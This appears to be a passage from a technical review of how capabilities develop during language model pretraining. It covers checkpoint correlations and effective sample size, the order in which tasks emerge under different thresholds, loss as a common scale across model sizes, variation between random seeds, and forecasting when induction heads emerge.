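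Across the eleven benchmarks, gains up to 1.0 trillion tokens were almost uncorrelated with gains after 2.5 trillion, with a correlation of 0.02. This correlation should have been high if the run had moved in one constant direction, as in the simplest version of the equation from Ruan's group, so the result doesn't support a constant direction. However, with only eleven benchmarks the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.6, and scores near a ceiling have less room to gain.

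A change in the training text may have caused the change of direction. At 1.0 trillion tokens, the ZGCM team switched to a mixture with more code and mathematics, added specialised reasoning data, and kept that mixture until the end of general pretraining. The late gains in code and mathematics may therefore reflect the new mixture rather than how those capabilities usually develop. A falling learning rate can't explain the change of direction, because the team kept the rate constant throughout general pretraining.

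Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, give another example of scores that don't move together. They trained some models briefly on artificial strings, such as interleaved brackets, before ordinary pretraining. Earlier researchers had suggested that this helps by teaching the model something about grammar. With one kind of bracket string, the average over ten benchmarks rose by at least 0.6 points in 9 of 12 combinations of model size and training text, but scores on a test of grammatical acceptability did not consistently rise with it.

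The researchers compared each model with an ordinary run at the same steps, every 1,000 steps from 5,000 to 10,000. Subtracting one run from the other removes any learning curve they share, without requiring a choice about how smooth the trend should be. They called a gain stable if its average over these six checkpoints was larger than its standard deviation. This is a reasonable check on noise, but the checkpoints aren't independent experiments because they come from the same run.

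### Why many checkpoints are few observations

Lag-one autocorrelation measures how similar neighbouring checkpoints are, as the correlation between each score in a series and the next. For two series of $n$ evenly spaced checkpoints with lag-one autocorrelations $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, whose similarity fades steadily with distance, the approximate number of independent observations behind their correlation is

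$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1 - \rho_1\rho_2}{1 + \rho_1\rho_2}.$$

With 80 checkpoints and an autocorrelation of 0.9 in both series, this is

$$80 \times \frac{1 - 0.81}{1 + 0.81} \approx 8.$$

With 80 independent observations, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.65. With 8, the interval would be about −0.3 to 0.9, so even the sign would be uncertain. At the same autocorrelation, the 61 to 94 checkpoints per run in the study by Hofmann's group would be equivalent to only six to ten independent observations, and the 54 checkpoints from ZGCM-1 would be equivalent to about six.

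Saving more checkpoints from the same stretch of training barely helps. If researchers halve the spacing, they have 160 checkpoints instead of 80, but the autocorrelation rises from 0.90 to about 0.95, so the effective number is still about 8. Dropping every other checkpoint from the original 80 would also lose almost no information.

Detrending usually lowers the autocorrelation. If it falls to 0.5 in both series, the 80 checkpoints provide about as much information as 48 independent observations. But a noisy test also lowers autocorrelation, because errors that differ from one checkpoint to the next make neighbouring scores less alike. This raises the effective number of observations even though the scores have become less informative about capabilities, so researchers need to report the test's reliability along with the effective number.

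### How to compare one run with the structure across models

None of these studies fits a factor model to the checkpoints of one run and compares the result with the factor structure across finished models. Such a comparison would need the same tasks, items, prompts and scoring rules for every checkpoint and every finished model. Testing each capability with several tasks would help to distinguish a change in the capability from a change specific to one test. The probability a model assigns to the correct answer is a better score than accuracy, because it keeps changing when accuracy is stuck at chance or near its ceiling.

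The next step is to test invariance. Researchers could estimate item difficulties separately from finished models, from the first half of a run and from the second half, after removing checkpoints that are still guessing. If the order of difficulty changes, the affected items should go. The same applies to whole tasks. In a factor model, the score on task $j$ at checkpoint $t$ is

$$x_{jt} = \nu_j + \lambda_j f_t + e_{jt},$$

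where $f_t$ is the factor, $\lambda_j$ the task's loading, $\nu_j$ its baseline and $e_{jt}$ everything specific to that task and checkpoint. If a model suddenly learns the answer format of one task, $\nu_j$ jumps although $f_t$ hasn't changed. If a test becomes more sensitive as training goes on, $\lambda_j$ rises, and the correlations rise with it.

Researchers would then analyse levels and detrended scores separately, using more than one degree of smoothing. An ordinary factor analysis treats the checkpoints as independent, which they aren't. A dynamic factor model adds an equation for how the factor carries over from one checkpoint to the next:

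$$f_t = \phi f_{t-1} + u_t,$$

where $\phi$ is the degree of persistence and $u_t$ is the new movement at checkpoint $t$. The task-specific terms $e_{jt}$ need a similar equation, or the model may mistake slow changes in one task for changes in a common factor. It's best to fit all this to a stretch of training with one data mixture and a steady learning rate.

The divergence $D$ from the COGITO study could then measure how far the run's correlation matrix is from the one across models. For nine uncorrelated tasks, its chance level is $72/(n - 11)$, where $n$ is the number of independent observations, so eighty checkpoints equivalent to eight observations aren't enough. Even with 48 observations, chance alone would produce a divergence of about 2. Researchers should simulate many runs with the between-model correlations and the real run's autocorrelation, then check whether the observed divergence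 is larger than in almost all the simulations.

The DataDecide models could address the shortage of observations. At each size, 25 models were trained on different text, so correlations across the finished models would not reflect differences in size. Their checkpoints would provide the correlations within runs. If each run had 20 usable checkpoints and a detrended autocorrelation of 0.5, it would provide about 12 independent observations, and the 25 runs together would provide about 300. The divergence expected by chance for nine tasks would then be only about 0.25. However, the models are small and may still be guessing on the harder benchmarks, and the pooled correlation matrix would describe only the average run, which can hide opposite patterns in different runs.

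## The order in which capabilities appear during training

Correlating scores within one run takes more independent observations than most runs provide. Comparing the order in which models learn tasks needs fewer, because it uses only one number per task from each run. That number is the emergence time, the first checkpoint at which the task's score passes a chosen threshold. Researchers rank the tasks by emergence time in each model and check how well the rankings agree. Agreement is often high, but part of it comes from how researchers define emergence and how they rank tasks that a model never learns.

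### The implicit curriculum study

Liu and colleagues propose that pretraining follows an "implicit curriculum", in which different models learn skills in roughly the same order, with simple skills before combinations of them. To test this, they wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. In the simple tasks, a model copies a string, capitalises a letter, forms a plural, translates a word, names a country's capital or does short sums. A composite task chains such steps, for example by turning "run" into "RUNNING". An answer counts only if it matches the expected one exactly. A few tasks have ten items or fewer, so one lucky answer can change their emergence time.

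The paper's text describes nine models: OLMo 2 (1B, 7B and 13B), Olmo 3 7B, Amber, CrystalCoder, and Pythia (410M, 1.4B and 12B). Its main correlation table also includes Pythia-2.8B, for a total of ten. The 45 pairs reported in the abstract match ten models, since nine would make only 36. Each model has about 20 checkpoints, taken no later than one trillion tokens into training.

Spearman's rank correlation, which is an ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks, was used to compare the order in which capabilities appeared in each pair of models. With a threshold of 80% accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. Copying and simple pronoun questions came early in every model. Changes of case came next, then plurals and verb forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Harder and composite tasks followed in a long tail.

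How closely two models' orders of emergence agreed depended more on the models' strength than on their family. The order for the smallest OLMo 2 model correlated more strongly with that of Pythia-1.4B (0.92) than with those of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models (0.80 and 0.72). The lowest correlation was between the smallest and largest models in the study, Pythia-410M and OLMo 2 13B. Training text seems to matter less. Amber was trained mostly on ordinary prose and CrystalCoder on a mixture with much more code, yet their orders correlated at 0.87.

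### Absolute and relative thresholds

The results above use an absolute threshold, a fixed score that is the same for every model. A relative threshold is a fixed share of the model's own best score on the task. The two can put the same tasks in opposite orders. Here is a weak model with five checkpoints:

| Task | Accuracy at checkpoints 1 to 5 | Reaches 50% accuracy | Reaches half of its own maximum |
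|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10%, 20%, 45%, 70%, 90% | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 3 |
| B | 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 20% | Never | Checkpoint 2 |

Task A comes first under the absolute threshold and task B comes first under the relative one, even though the model never answers more than a fifth of B's questions correctly. If a stronger model learned both tasks well, A before B, its order would match the weak model's under the absolute threshold but not under the relative one.

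The choice of threshold had a large effect in the study by Liu and colleagues. An appendix gives results for four definitions, using the 36 pairs of nine models:

| Definition of emergence | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Half of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
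| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

They prefer absolute thresholds because a weak model can reach a relative threshold early without being any good at the task. Chang, Tu and Bergen found this problem in an earlier study, *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2024). They trained five models with 124 million parameters and tracked how well each predicted a million words in context. They defined a word's "age of acquisition" as the point at which the model had made half of its eventual improvement over chance, which is a relative threshold. Some very unlikely words seemed to be among the first that the models learned. But in 96% of 122 such cases, the model never improved on chance by more than 5%, so it had barely learned the word at all.

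Absolute thresholds have problems too. Three of the logic tasks have 12 true-or-false questions each, and a model that guesses has a 39% chance of getting at least seven right. Passing a 50% threshold on those tasks is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned them. The 80% threshold is safer, particularly when a model has to pass it at three checkpoints in a row, but more tasks then count as never learned.

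### How tasks that never emerge affect the correlation

When Liu and colleagues use an absolute threshold, they put all the tasks that a model never learns into one group at the end of its ranking. If two models fail at the same tasks, this group raises the correlation between their rankings, even if they learned the other tasks in different orders.

Take ten tasks, of which five never emerge in either model. Those five share the average of ranks 6 to 10, which is 8. Let the other five emerge in exactly opposite orders, so that one model has ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the other 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. The average rank is 5.5 in both models. The sum of squared deviations from it is 72.5 in each model, and the sum of the products of the deviations is 52.5, so Spearman's correlation is

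$$\rho = \frac{52.5}{72.5} = 0.72.$$

The two models learn their five tasks in opposite orders, yet the correlation is still high enough to suggest strong agreement. If the order of those five tasks were random instead, the expected correlation would be 0.86, which is higher than the average in the main results.

For a large set of tasks, let $q$ be the share that neither model learns, and let the rest emerge in random order. The expected correlation is then

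$$\rho = \frac{3q}{3q + (1-q)^2}.$$

This is 0.27 if 10% of the tasks never emerge, 0.48 if 20% never do and 0.77 if 40% never do. An average of 0.81 would require about 44% of the tasks never to emerge.

The published correlations don't include a count of the tasks that neither model learned. There must be at least a dozen or so, because the researchers dropped 12 of the 38 composite tasks from a later analysis for staying near zero throughout training. Most of these involve spelling a word backwards. Twelve unlearned tasks out of 91 would produce a correlation of about 0.34 even if the two models learned the rest in unrelated orders. The 0.93 between the two larger OLMo 2 models is harder to explain this way, because neither model would have learned about 62% of the tasks. Models probably do share an order, but 0.81 overstates how closely they agree on it.

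A relative threshold has the opposite fault. Every task reaches 80% of its own best score at some checkpoint, so unlearned tasks are scattered through the ranking, in positions that depend largely on noise, rather than grouped at the end. This probably explains part of the drop from about 0.8 to 0.5.

Comparing only stronger models reduces the problem, because they leave fewer tasks unlearned. Five of the models had at least 7 billion parameters and checkpoints covering a trillion tokens. With a threshold of 80% of the best score, the average correlation across their ten pairs is 0.65, compared with 0.50 across all pairs. With a threshold of half the best score, the increase is smaller, from 0.53 to 0.57. A better analysis would rank only the tasks that both models learned, and report separately how much the sets of tasks they learned overlap.

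### Whether difficulty alone could produce the same order

Two models could learn tasks in the same order simply because some tasks are harder for every model. The item response model that Hofmann and colleagues used to score checkpoints shows how this would work. With $b_j$ and $a_j$ as the difficulty and discrimination of task $j$, accuracy reaches a threshold $p$ when

$$\theta = b_j + \frac{1}{a_j}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

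The right-hand side does not depend on the model. Any two models whose ability rises steadily will therefore pass the tasks in the same order, regardless of how quickly they learn or whether any task builds on another. A little noise in the emergence times would lower the correlation from 1 to 0.81.

Difficulty alone would also weaken agreement under relative thresholds. When a task is far too hard for a model, its accuracy grows roughly in proportion to $e^{a_j\theta}$. Accuracy then reaches half of its final value when ability is $0.69/a_j$ below its final level, no matter how hard the task is. Tasks far beyond the model would therefore all seem to emerge at about the same time, and noise would determine their order.

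To test whether difficulty alone explains the shared order, researchers would need to measure difficulty separately, for example from the scores of finished models outside the comparison. They could then calculate the partial correlation between two models' orders with difficulty held constant. If the two orders correlate at 0.81 and each correlates at 0.85 with difficulty, the partial correlation is 0.32. If each correlates at 0.90 with difficulty, the partial correlation is zero.

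Calling a task difficult doesn't explain why it is hard for models. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews several explanations of why models learn some tasks before others. A model may learn some tasks sooner because they are more common in its training text. Some tasks may be combinations of others, and broad training may provide what a model needs for a narrower skill later. All of these explanations are compatible with different models learning tasks in the same order.

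The composite tasks provide somewhat better evidence that skills build on one another. Liu and colleagues report that in 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than any of its parts. In 19 cases it emerged before one part, and in three cases before both. They don't explain why there are 76 cases, twice the number of composite tasks they list. If three tasks emerged in random order without ties, the composite would come last a third of the time and first a third of the time, so 54 of 76 is well above chance.

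However, the rule counts ties as correct, so a composite that never emerges always counts as a success. If the 12 composites that stayed near zero make up the same share of the 76 cases as of the 38 listed tasks, they would account for 24 of the 54 successes. The other composites would then be in the expected order in 30 of 52 cases, or 58%.

A composite skill is also likely to appear after its parts because the model has to get every part right. If a model gets each of two steps right 85% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets both right only 72% of the time, so each step has passed the 80% threshold but the composite hasn't. This would happen even if practising the steps did nothing to help the model learn the combination. Researchers can only establish whether that practice helps by changing what a model is trained on.

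All three cases in which the composite beat both of its parts involved finding a first letter. The task design may explain this. The simple version asks for the first letter of a whole sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites ask for the first letter of a single word, so the simple version may be harder than the step the composite needs. Models can also guess some answers, since many French words begin with the same letter as their English translations.

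### Predicting a learning curve from a model's internal states

If tasks that a model handles in similar ways also develop together, its internal states should help to predict their learning curves. Liu and colleagues tested this with function vectors. In most of their models, a function vector was the average internal state at the end of a prompt, taken over the prompts for one task that the model answered correctly. They left out one composite at a time and predicted its accuracy at each checkpoint from the other tasks' accuracies at that checkpoint, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors:

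$$\hat{a}_c(t) = k_c^{\top}(K + \lambda I)^{-1}y_t.$$

Here $y_t$ contains the other tasks' accuracies at checkpoint $t$, $k_c$ contains those tasks' similarities to the missing composite task, and $K$ contains their similarities to one another. The constant $\lambda$ limits overfitting.

Across nine models, the predictions for 26 composite tasks had an average $R^2$ of 0.68 to 0.84. When the researchers used only simple tasks as predictors, $R^2$ fell in most models, ranging from 0.49 to 0.86, and the average error rose in all of them, by 13.5 percentage points overall. The researchers conclude that composite tasks share something that their parts don't capture.

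The errors are more informative than $R^2$, which is a squared correlation here and so doesn't measure whether the predicted curve is too high or too low overall. A prediction that was 30 points too low at every checkpoint could still have an $R^2$ of 1. For Pythia-410M, removing the other composites raised $R^2$ from 0.68 to 0.72, while the average error grew from about 20 points to 30. Any two rising curves correlate, so the method needs to beat a simple average of all the other tasks' curves, but the results table doesn't include that baseline.

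Function vectors come from correct answers, so they are only available once a model can do the task at least some of the time. The method can therefore reconstruct how a model learned a task, but it can't forecast when a model will learn a task it still can't do. Developers would want that forecast when monitoring a training run.

### Similar phases in different architectures

Models also go through similar phases in how they predict single words, which researchers often describe with n-grams, sequences of $n$ words. A 1-gram model predicts each word from its overall frequency, and a 5-gram model predicts it from the four words before it. In the five runs that Chang and colleagues studied, the models' predictions were closest to those of a 1-gram model at around step 1,000, and then to those of 2-gram, 3-gram, 4-gram and 5-gram models, in that order. The models also learned frequent words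 earlier.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, extended this to more than 1,400 checkpoints, including those of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and two sizes of GPT-2 trained on different text. They also trained 18 small models, six each of the transformer, which nearly all current language models use, and two alternative architectures, Mamba and RWKV. They trained all three architectures on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the probabilities that any two of the 18 models gave to the test words correlated at 0.93 or more.

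The researchers then tried to predict each model's word probabilities from three simple measures: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and how similar its meaning was to that of the preceding words. In every model, word frequency became important first, then lost influence as 5-gram probability became more important, and finally both levelled off.

The three measures explained 86% to 98% of the variance in the models' word probabilities, depending on the model, but only early in training, when those probabilities followed word frequency most closely. At that stage, models do little more than reproduce word frequencies and do not yet do well on ordinary benchmarks. The share of variance explained then fell sharply, although it stayed above 50% even for the largest models. The evidence about architecture is also limited, because the Mamba and RWKV models had at most 169 million parameters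 and trained on only about 2 billion tokens.

The timing varied much more than the order. Larger Pythia models generally reached each phase earlier than smaller ones, but the larger GPT-2 model reached them later. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction itself may largely determine the phases. This is plausible, since single words occur far more often than any particular five-word sequence, so a model can learn word frequencies from much less text. If so, the order mostly reflects language statistics, and we may not be able to infer much from it about the order in which models learn arithmetic or translation.

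In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared grammar with meaning. They measured how strongly Pythia models and Olmo 3 preferred correct word forms, such as "I love books." over "I love book." In Pythia, this preference began to grow by about 100 million training tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. Checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart, roughly the spacing Liu's group gives for its own study, would miss nearly all of this change.

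Shirin Abkenar and colleagues tracked meaning by comparing each word's internal vector with its vector at the last checkpoint. The vectors settled after about 100 billion tokens in Pythia and 2 trillion in Olmo 3, much later than the grammatical preferences did. Abkenar and colleagues conclude that models learn word forms before meanings.

However, the grammar test compares correct forms with incorrect ones, while the vector test compares a model with its own final state and so has the same weakness as a relative threshold. Both models' vectors settled about a third of the way through training, even though Olmo 3 had seen 20 times as much text as the other model by then. The timing may therefore reflect the length of the run or its learning-rate schedule rather than how much text a model needs to learn what words mean.

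### Order over training and order over size

We can also compare the order in which one model learns tasks during training with the order in which tasks appear as finished models get larger. In the second order, a task's rank depends on the size of the smallest finished model that can do it.

The order in which capabilities appear as model size increases can differ from the order in which they appear during training, even if tasks emerge in the same order in every run. For example, one task might require recalling a rare fact, while another requires a large model but little text. In a family trained on 300 billion tokens, even the smallest finished model may recall the fact, while only the largest can do the other task, so recall comes first in order of size. During the largest model's run, however, the other task might emerge after 20 billion tokens and recall only after 150 billion.

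The orders would match if everything depended on the loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token. In a common scaling law, the loss of a model with $N$ parameters after $D$ training tokens is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $E$, $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to data. Suppose each task emerges when the loss falls below a level $L_j$ that is the same for all models. More training and more parameters both lower the loss, so tasks with a higher $L_j$ come first either way. A small model can't get below $E + A/N^{\alpha}$ however long it trains, and it will never learn the tasks that need a lower loss.

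Several studies have tested this by comparing models of different sizes at the same loss instead of the same step. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) used checkpoints of Meta's OPT models at six sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They plotted average accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks against perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on held-out text, and the curves for different sizes largely overlapped. They concluded that models of all sizes learn the same things in the same order.

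Their other results show how this could happen. They generated texts to which a small model assigned a higher probability than a large one did. These texts were mostly grammatical but made little sense. The 125-million-parameter model got better at predicting them throughout training, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model got better at first and then worse. Larger models thus seem to pass through a stage at which the smallest one stops. But perplexity on these texts was less closely tied to overall perplexity than it was for other generated texts, so models with the same perplexity aren't interchangeable. Averaging over 74 tasks may also hide differences in the order in which models of different sizes learn them.

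The results also count against the strict version of Ruan's equation, which predicts that models from one family have the same capabilities after equal training computation. At equal computation, smaller OPT models, except the smallest, did better than larger ones on the 74 tasks. Loss predicted performance on these tasks better than computation did.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text and tested them every 43 billion tokens. On each of the 12 benchmarks, the results for the three sizes fell on one curve when plotted against training loss. The results for 28 smaller models, each trained through its own complete learning-rate schedule, also largely fell on common curves, so the pattern isn't limited to checkpoints from unfinished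 runs.

Eight benchmarks improved from the beginning. The other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and GSM8K in English and Chinese) stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues checked whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the threshold, but the threshold also appeared in the probability of the correct answer, which changes continuously. They suggest that these four benchmarks improved later because they are harder. The reading test RACE has a similar multiple-choice format to MMLU but improved from the start, so the format alone can't explain the delay.

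*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) reports a similar result for checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. On each task, performance began to improve at about the same loss at all three sizes, both with a few examples in the prompt and after fine-tuning on the task.

These studies support loss as a common scale for models that share training text, but they provide less evidence about the order in which individual tasks improve. Du's results separate the tasks into only two groups, and the four tasks in the later group all began to improve at about the same loss. Du's data from Meta's LLaMA models also include one exception to the common scale. During roughly the first tenth of its training, the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models at the same loss, although smoothing in the published curves may have caused this.

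Comparing losses between families is harder. In the OPT study, performance on a set of tasks that improve abruptly with model size began to rise sharply at a perplexity of about 8. Du's loss threshold of 2.2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 9, but the match may be a coincidence, because the two studies used different texts and tokenized them differently. To put the models from Liu's study on one scale, researchers would have to measure every checkpoint's loss on the same held-out text and express it per byte instead of per token. They could then compare the loss at which each ability emerges during a training run with the loss at which it emerges among finished models of increasing size.

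## Runs that differ only in their random seed

Nearly all the models in the studies of emergence order were each trained only once. If a task emerges late in such a run, the cause may be the recipe (the architecture, training text and settings) or unlucky initial weights or batches. Training the same recipe with many seeds helps separate these causes, because the average over the runs estimates the recipe's learning curve and the spread around it shows how much individual runs differ by chance.

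Researchers can train the same model several times with different random seeds, but they can't do the equivalent with people. One person would have to live several times, each time with a slightly different start and the same experiences in a different order. Identical twins come closest, but they provide only two lives, and researchers control neither.

Some papers now warn readers about results from single runs. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked three models with about a billion parameters each, including their attention heads, the parts of a transformer that fetch information from earlier tokens. In one of the models, OLMo, the share of heads that attend mostly to the start of the text rose from 7% to 70% between two checkpoints. The paper cautions that this describes one run, and that another run of the same recipe might develop differently.

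PolyPythias seeds change the initial weights and the batches together, so comparing these runs can't show which matters more. EleutherAI has also released runs at 160 million parameters that differ from the original only in their initial weights. Comparing the spread of their results with the spread across the ordinary seeds would give a first estimate of how much the initial weights contribute to the variation.

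### How stable the PolyPythias runs are

Van der Wal and colleagues compared the ten runs at each of the five PolyPythias sizes. Accuracy at each size was mostly similar across seeds. It started to improve around step 1,000 at every size, then fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410 million parameters. By about step 10,000, the models' internal states contained most of the linguistic information they would ever contain.

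Runs with similar accuracy still gave different answers. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two runs give the same answer and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. On two science benchmarks, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, probably because all the runs started with the same wrong default answers. It then settled at about 0.5. With four equally common answer options, that means the same answer on only 62.5% of questions. Item difficulties estimated from one run would therefore partly reflect its seed.

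Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) found in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* that, across the 410-million-parameter runs, results on individual items varied most on HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC Challenge. Van der Wal's group found that even these models score near chance on ARC Challenge, so much of the variation there may come from guessing.

Van der Wal and colleagues also looked for phases in the weights. They calculated statistics such as the average size and variance of the weights at each checkpoint, then fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics, which assigns each checkpoint to one of five states. The table gives the average step at which runs moved to the next state and the spread across seeds.

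| Parameters | First change | Second change | Third change | Fourth change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31 million | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
| 70 million | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160 million | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
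| 410 million, without two outliers | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

In models with up to 160 million parameters, the timing of each change differs by only a few thousand steps between seeds. Part of this similarity may come from the learning-rate schedule, which is the same in every run and affects how fast the weights change. At 410 million parameters, the timing of the first three changes varies by more than 20,000 steps, even without the outliers. The paper's text describes the timing as mostly consistent and places the first three changes before step 10,000, but in its table only the first change occurs that early, and only for the four smaller sizes.

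The two outliers, seeds 3 and 4 of the largest size, were the only runs of the 50 with sudden jumps in training loss. Van der Wal and colleagues counted a run as an outlier if its final accuracy on any of four tasks was more than two standard deviations from the average of the ten seeds. This rule can miss failures when two runs fail together. If two of ten runs have equally low accuracy and the other eight have the same higher accuracy, the two low runs are at most two standard deviations from the average, because they also increase the standard deviation.

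The weights of both outliers began to develop in unusual ways long before their accuracy dropped. However, the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final performance reliably from its sequence of states. With the complete sequences, their regression explained 99% of the variance among the 410-million-parameter runs. But it had only ten runs and four free predictors, so it would explain about 44% of the variance even in pure noise. The poor runs also make the remaining variance easier to explain.

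### Success and failure across seeds

For some capabilities, the average score across many runs is not close to any single run's score. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained the same small models with many seeds and found that final scores often fell into a high cluster and a low one.

| Task | Seeds per setting | Results as models grew |
|---|---|---|
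| Adding 40-digit numbers after training on up to 35 digits | 200 | Highly successful runs appeared at 3 layers, or at 2 attention heads per layer; the share of runs above 20% accuracy then rose gradually |
| Counting sequences of length 60 after training on lengths up to 30 | 250 | No run succeeded with 1 layer; about 75% did with 2 layers; the low cluster disappeared in the largest models |
| MMLU, after resetting the last layers of a trained model | 80 | Two clusters at 0.5 billion parameters; all runs near or above 25% accuracy at 1.5 billion |
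| Turning statements into questions | 80 | Most runs near 70% accuracy with 3 layers; most at 100% and some at 0% with 6 layers |

In the question task, the training examples fit two rules. The correct one moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, and a simpler one moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The two rules give different answers on the test sentences, so a score of 0% means the model consistently applies the wrong rule. Larger models became more consistent, but with some seeds they still learned the wrong rule.

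The MMLU result is less informative about knowledge. The low cluster was near 0% because those models didn't give valid multiple-choice answers, and the high cluster began at 25%, the score for guessing. Zhao and colleagues started with finished Qwen2.5 models instead of pretraining from scratch. They gave the last attention layer and the output layer new random weights, then continued training on a mixture with 10% MMLU questions. The main text gives 80 seeds for these experiments, but the appendix gives 20 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

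If a share $p$ of runs succeeds, the average score is

$$\bar{x} = p\,\mu_{\text{high}} + (1-p)\,\mu_{\text{low}},$$

where $\mu_{\text{high}}$ and $\mu_{\text{low}}$ are the averages of the two clusters. With 60% of runs at 95% accuracy and the rest at 5%, the average is 59%, which is far from every run. The average can rise because more runs succeed or because the successful ones get better. In the counting task, the average even fell over a range of model widths because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving.

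Variation between seeds matters for claims about the model size at which a capability emerges. Suppose 40% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 36% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, which looks like a sudden breakthrough. There is also a 16% chance of seeing the reverse, as if the larger model had lost the capability. So when each size has only one run, the order in which tasks emerge with size depends partly on chance.

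The clusters also appear in continuous measures, so they are not just an effect of all-or-nothing scoring. Zhao and colleagues found two clusters in the largest prediction error on any token of the answer for addition, and in the prediction error on MMLU answers. General training loss, by contrast, had a single smooth peak across seeds. This shows that similar losses can go with very different capabilities, but it doesn't rule out a loss threshold, because a threshold in the middle of a smooth distribution would also divide runs into successes and failures. Comparing the losses of successful and failed runs would help to settle whether there is a threshold.

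Some failed runs may simply be late. If a capability appears abruptly at time $\tau_s$ in the run with seed $s$, the share of successful runs after $T$ steps is

$$p(T) = P(\tau_s \le T).$$

If the random seed affects when a run learns a task, the runs' scores would form two clusters at any checkpoint where only some runs have learned it. Training the others for longer would show whether they catch up. Baherwani and colleagues found that the seed affects when Pythia models learn simple tasks.

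### Forecasting emergence seed by seed

If timing varies between seeds, an early sign inside the model might show when a particular run will acquire a capability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested this for induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" occurred earlier in the text and "A" occurs again, the model predicts "B". Induction depends on two kinds of attention head: previous-token heads, which carry information from each token to the next, and induction heads, which use that information to find the token that followed the earlier "A".

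Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages, changing only the seed. He recorded an alarm when the previous-token score reached 0.10. He counted induction as having emerged when, on two tests in a row, the model predicted repeated text better than new text by at least 2 nats, which means it gave the right tokens about seven times the probability.

Across the 30 runs, induction emerged between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm always came earlier, by 825 to 1,125 steps (median 975). Seeds with earlier alarms also tended to develop induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A rule based on training loss gave the same correlation, but its median warning was only 50 steps, so it mostly detected a change already under way.

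Howe used 15 of the runs to set a 300-step interval for the forecast, and the interval contained the emergence time in each of the other 15. Without the alarm, an interval covering all 30 runs would have to be 1,750 steps wide, so the alarm made the forecast about six times more precise. He then applied the same rule, unchanged, to new runs. Its forecast was right in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

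To count false alarms, Howe also trained models that couldn't learn induction, either because their text had no repetition or because they had only one layer. None of the 15 in the original experiment set off the alarm. He then designed a language in which previous-token heads are useful for something else, and the alarm went off in all 10 runs that couldn't learn induction. A combined rule, which also required an early improvement in predicting repeated text, gave no false alarms in those 10 runs. Overall, Howe reports no false alarms in 33 runs that couldn't learn induction when the rule suits the language, but the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 11%.

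The 975-step gap between the alarm and emergence depends on the training settings. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size made it about 2.3 times longer. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came at 84% of the emergence step, so Howe replaced the fixed gap with a prediction that emergence would come between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step. Emergence fell within this interval in all five runs of a further test, but the test was easier to pass because the interval is wide. For an alarm at step 5,500, it runs from 6,105 to 7,480, which is almost as wide as the whole range of emergence times in the first 30 runs.

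The previous-token head also appears before induction in public checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo and OLMo 2. Howe used one run per configuration, so these checkpoints can't be used to test forecasts for individual seeds. PolyPythias has ten runs per size, but no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, when induction appears in the Pythia models he tested.

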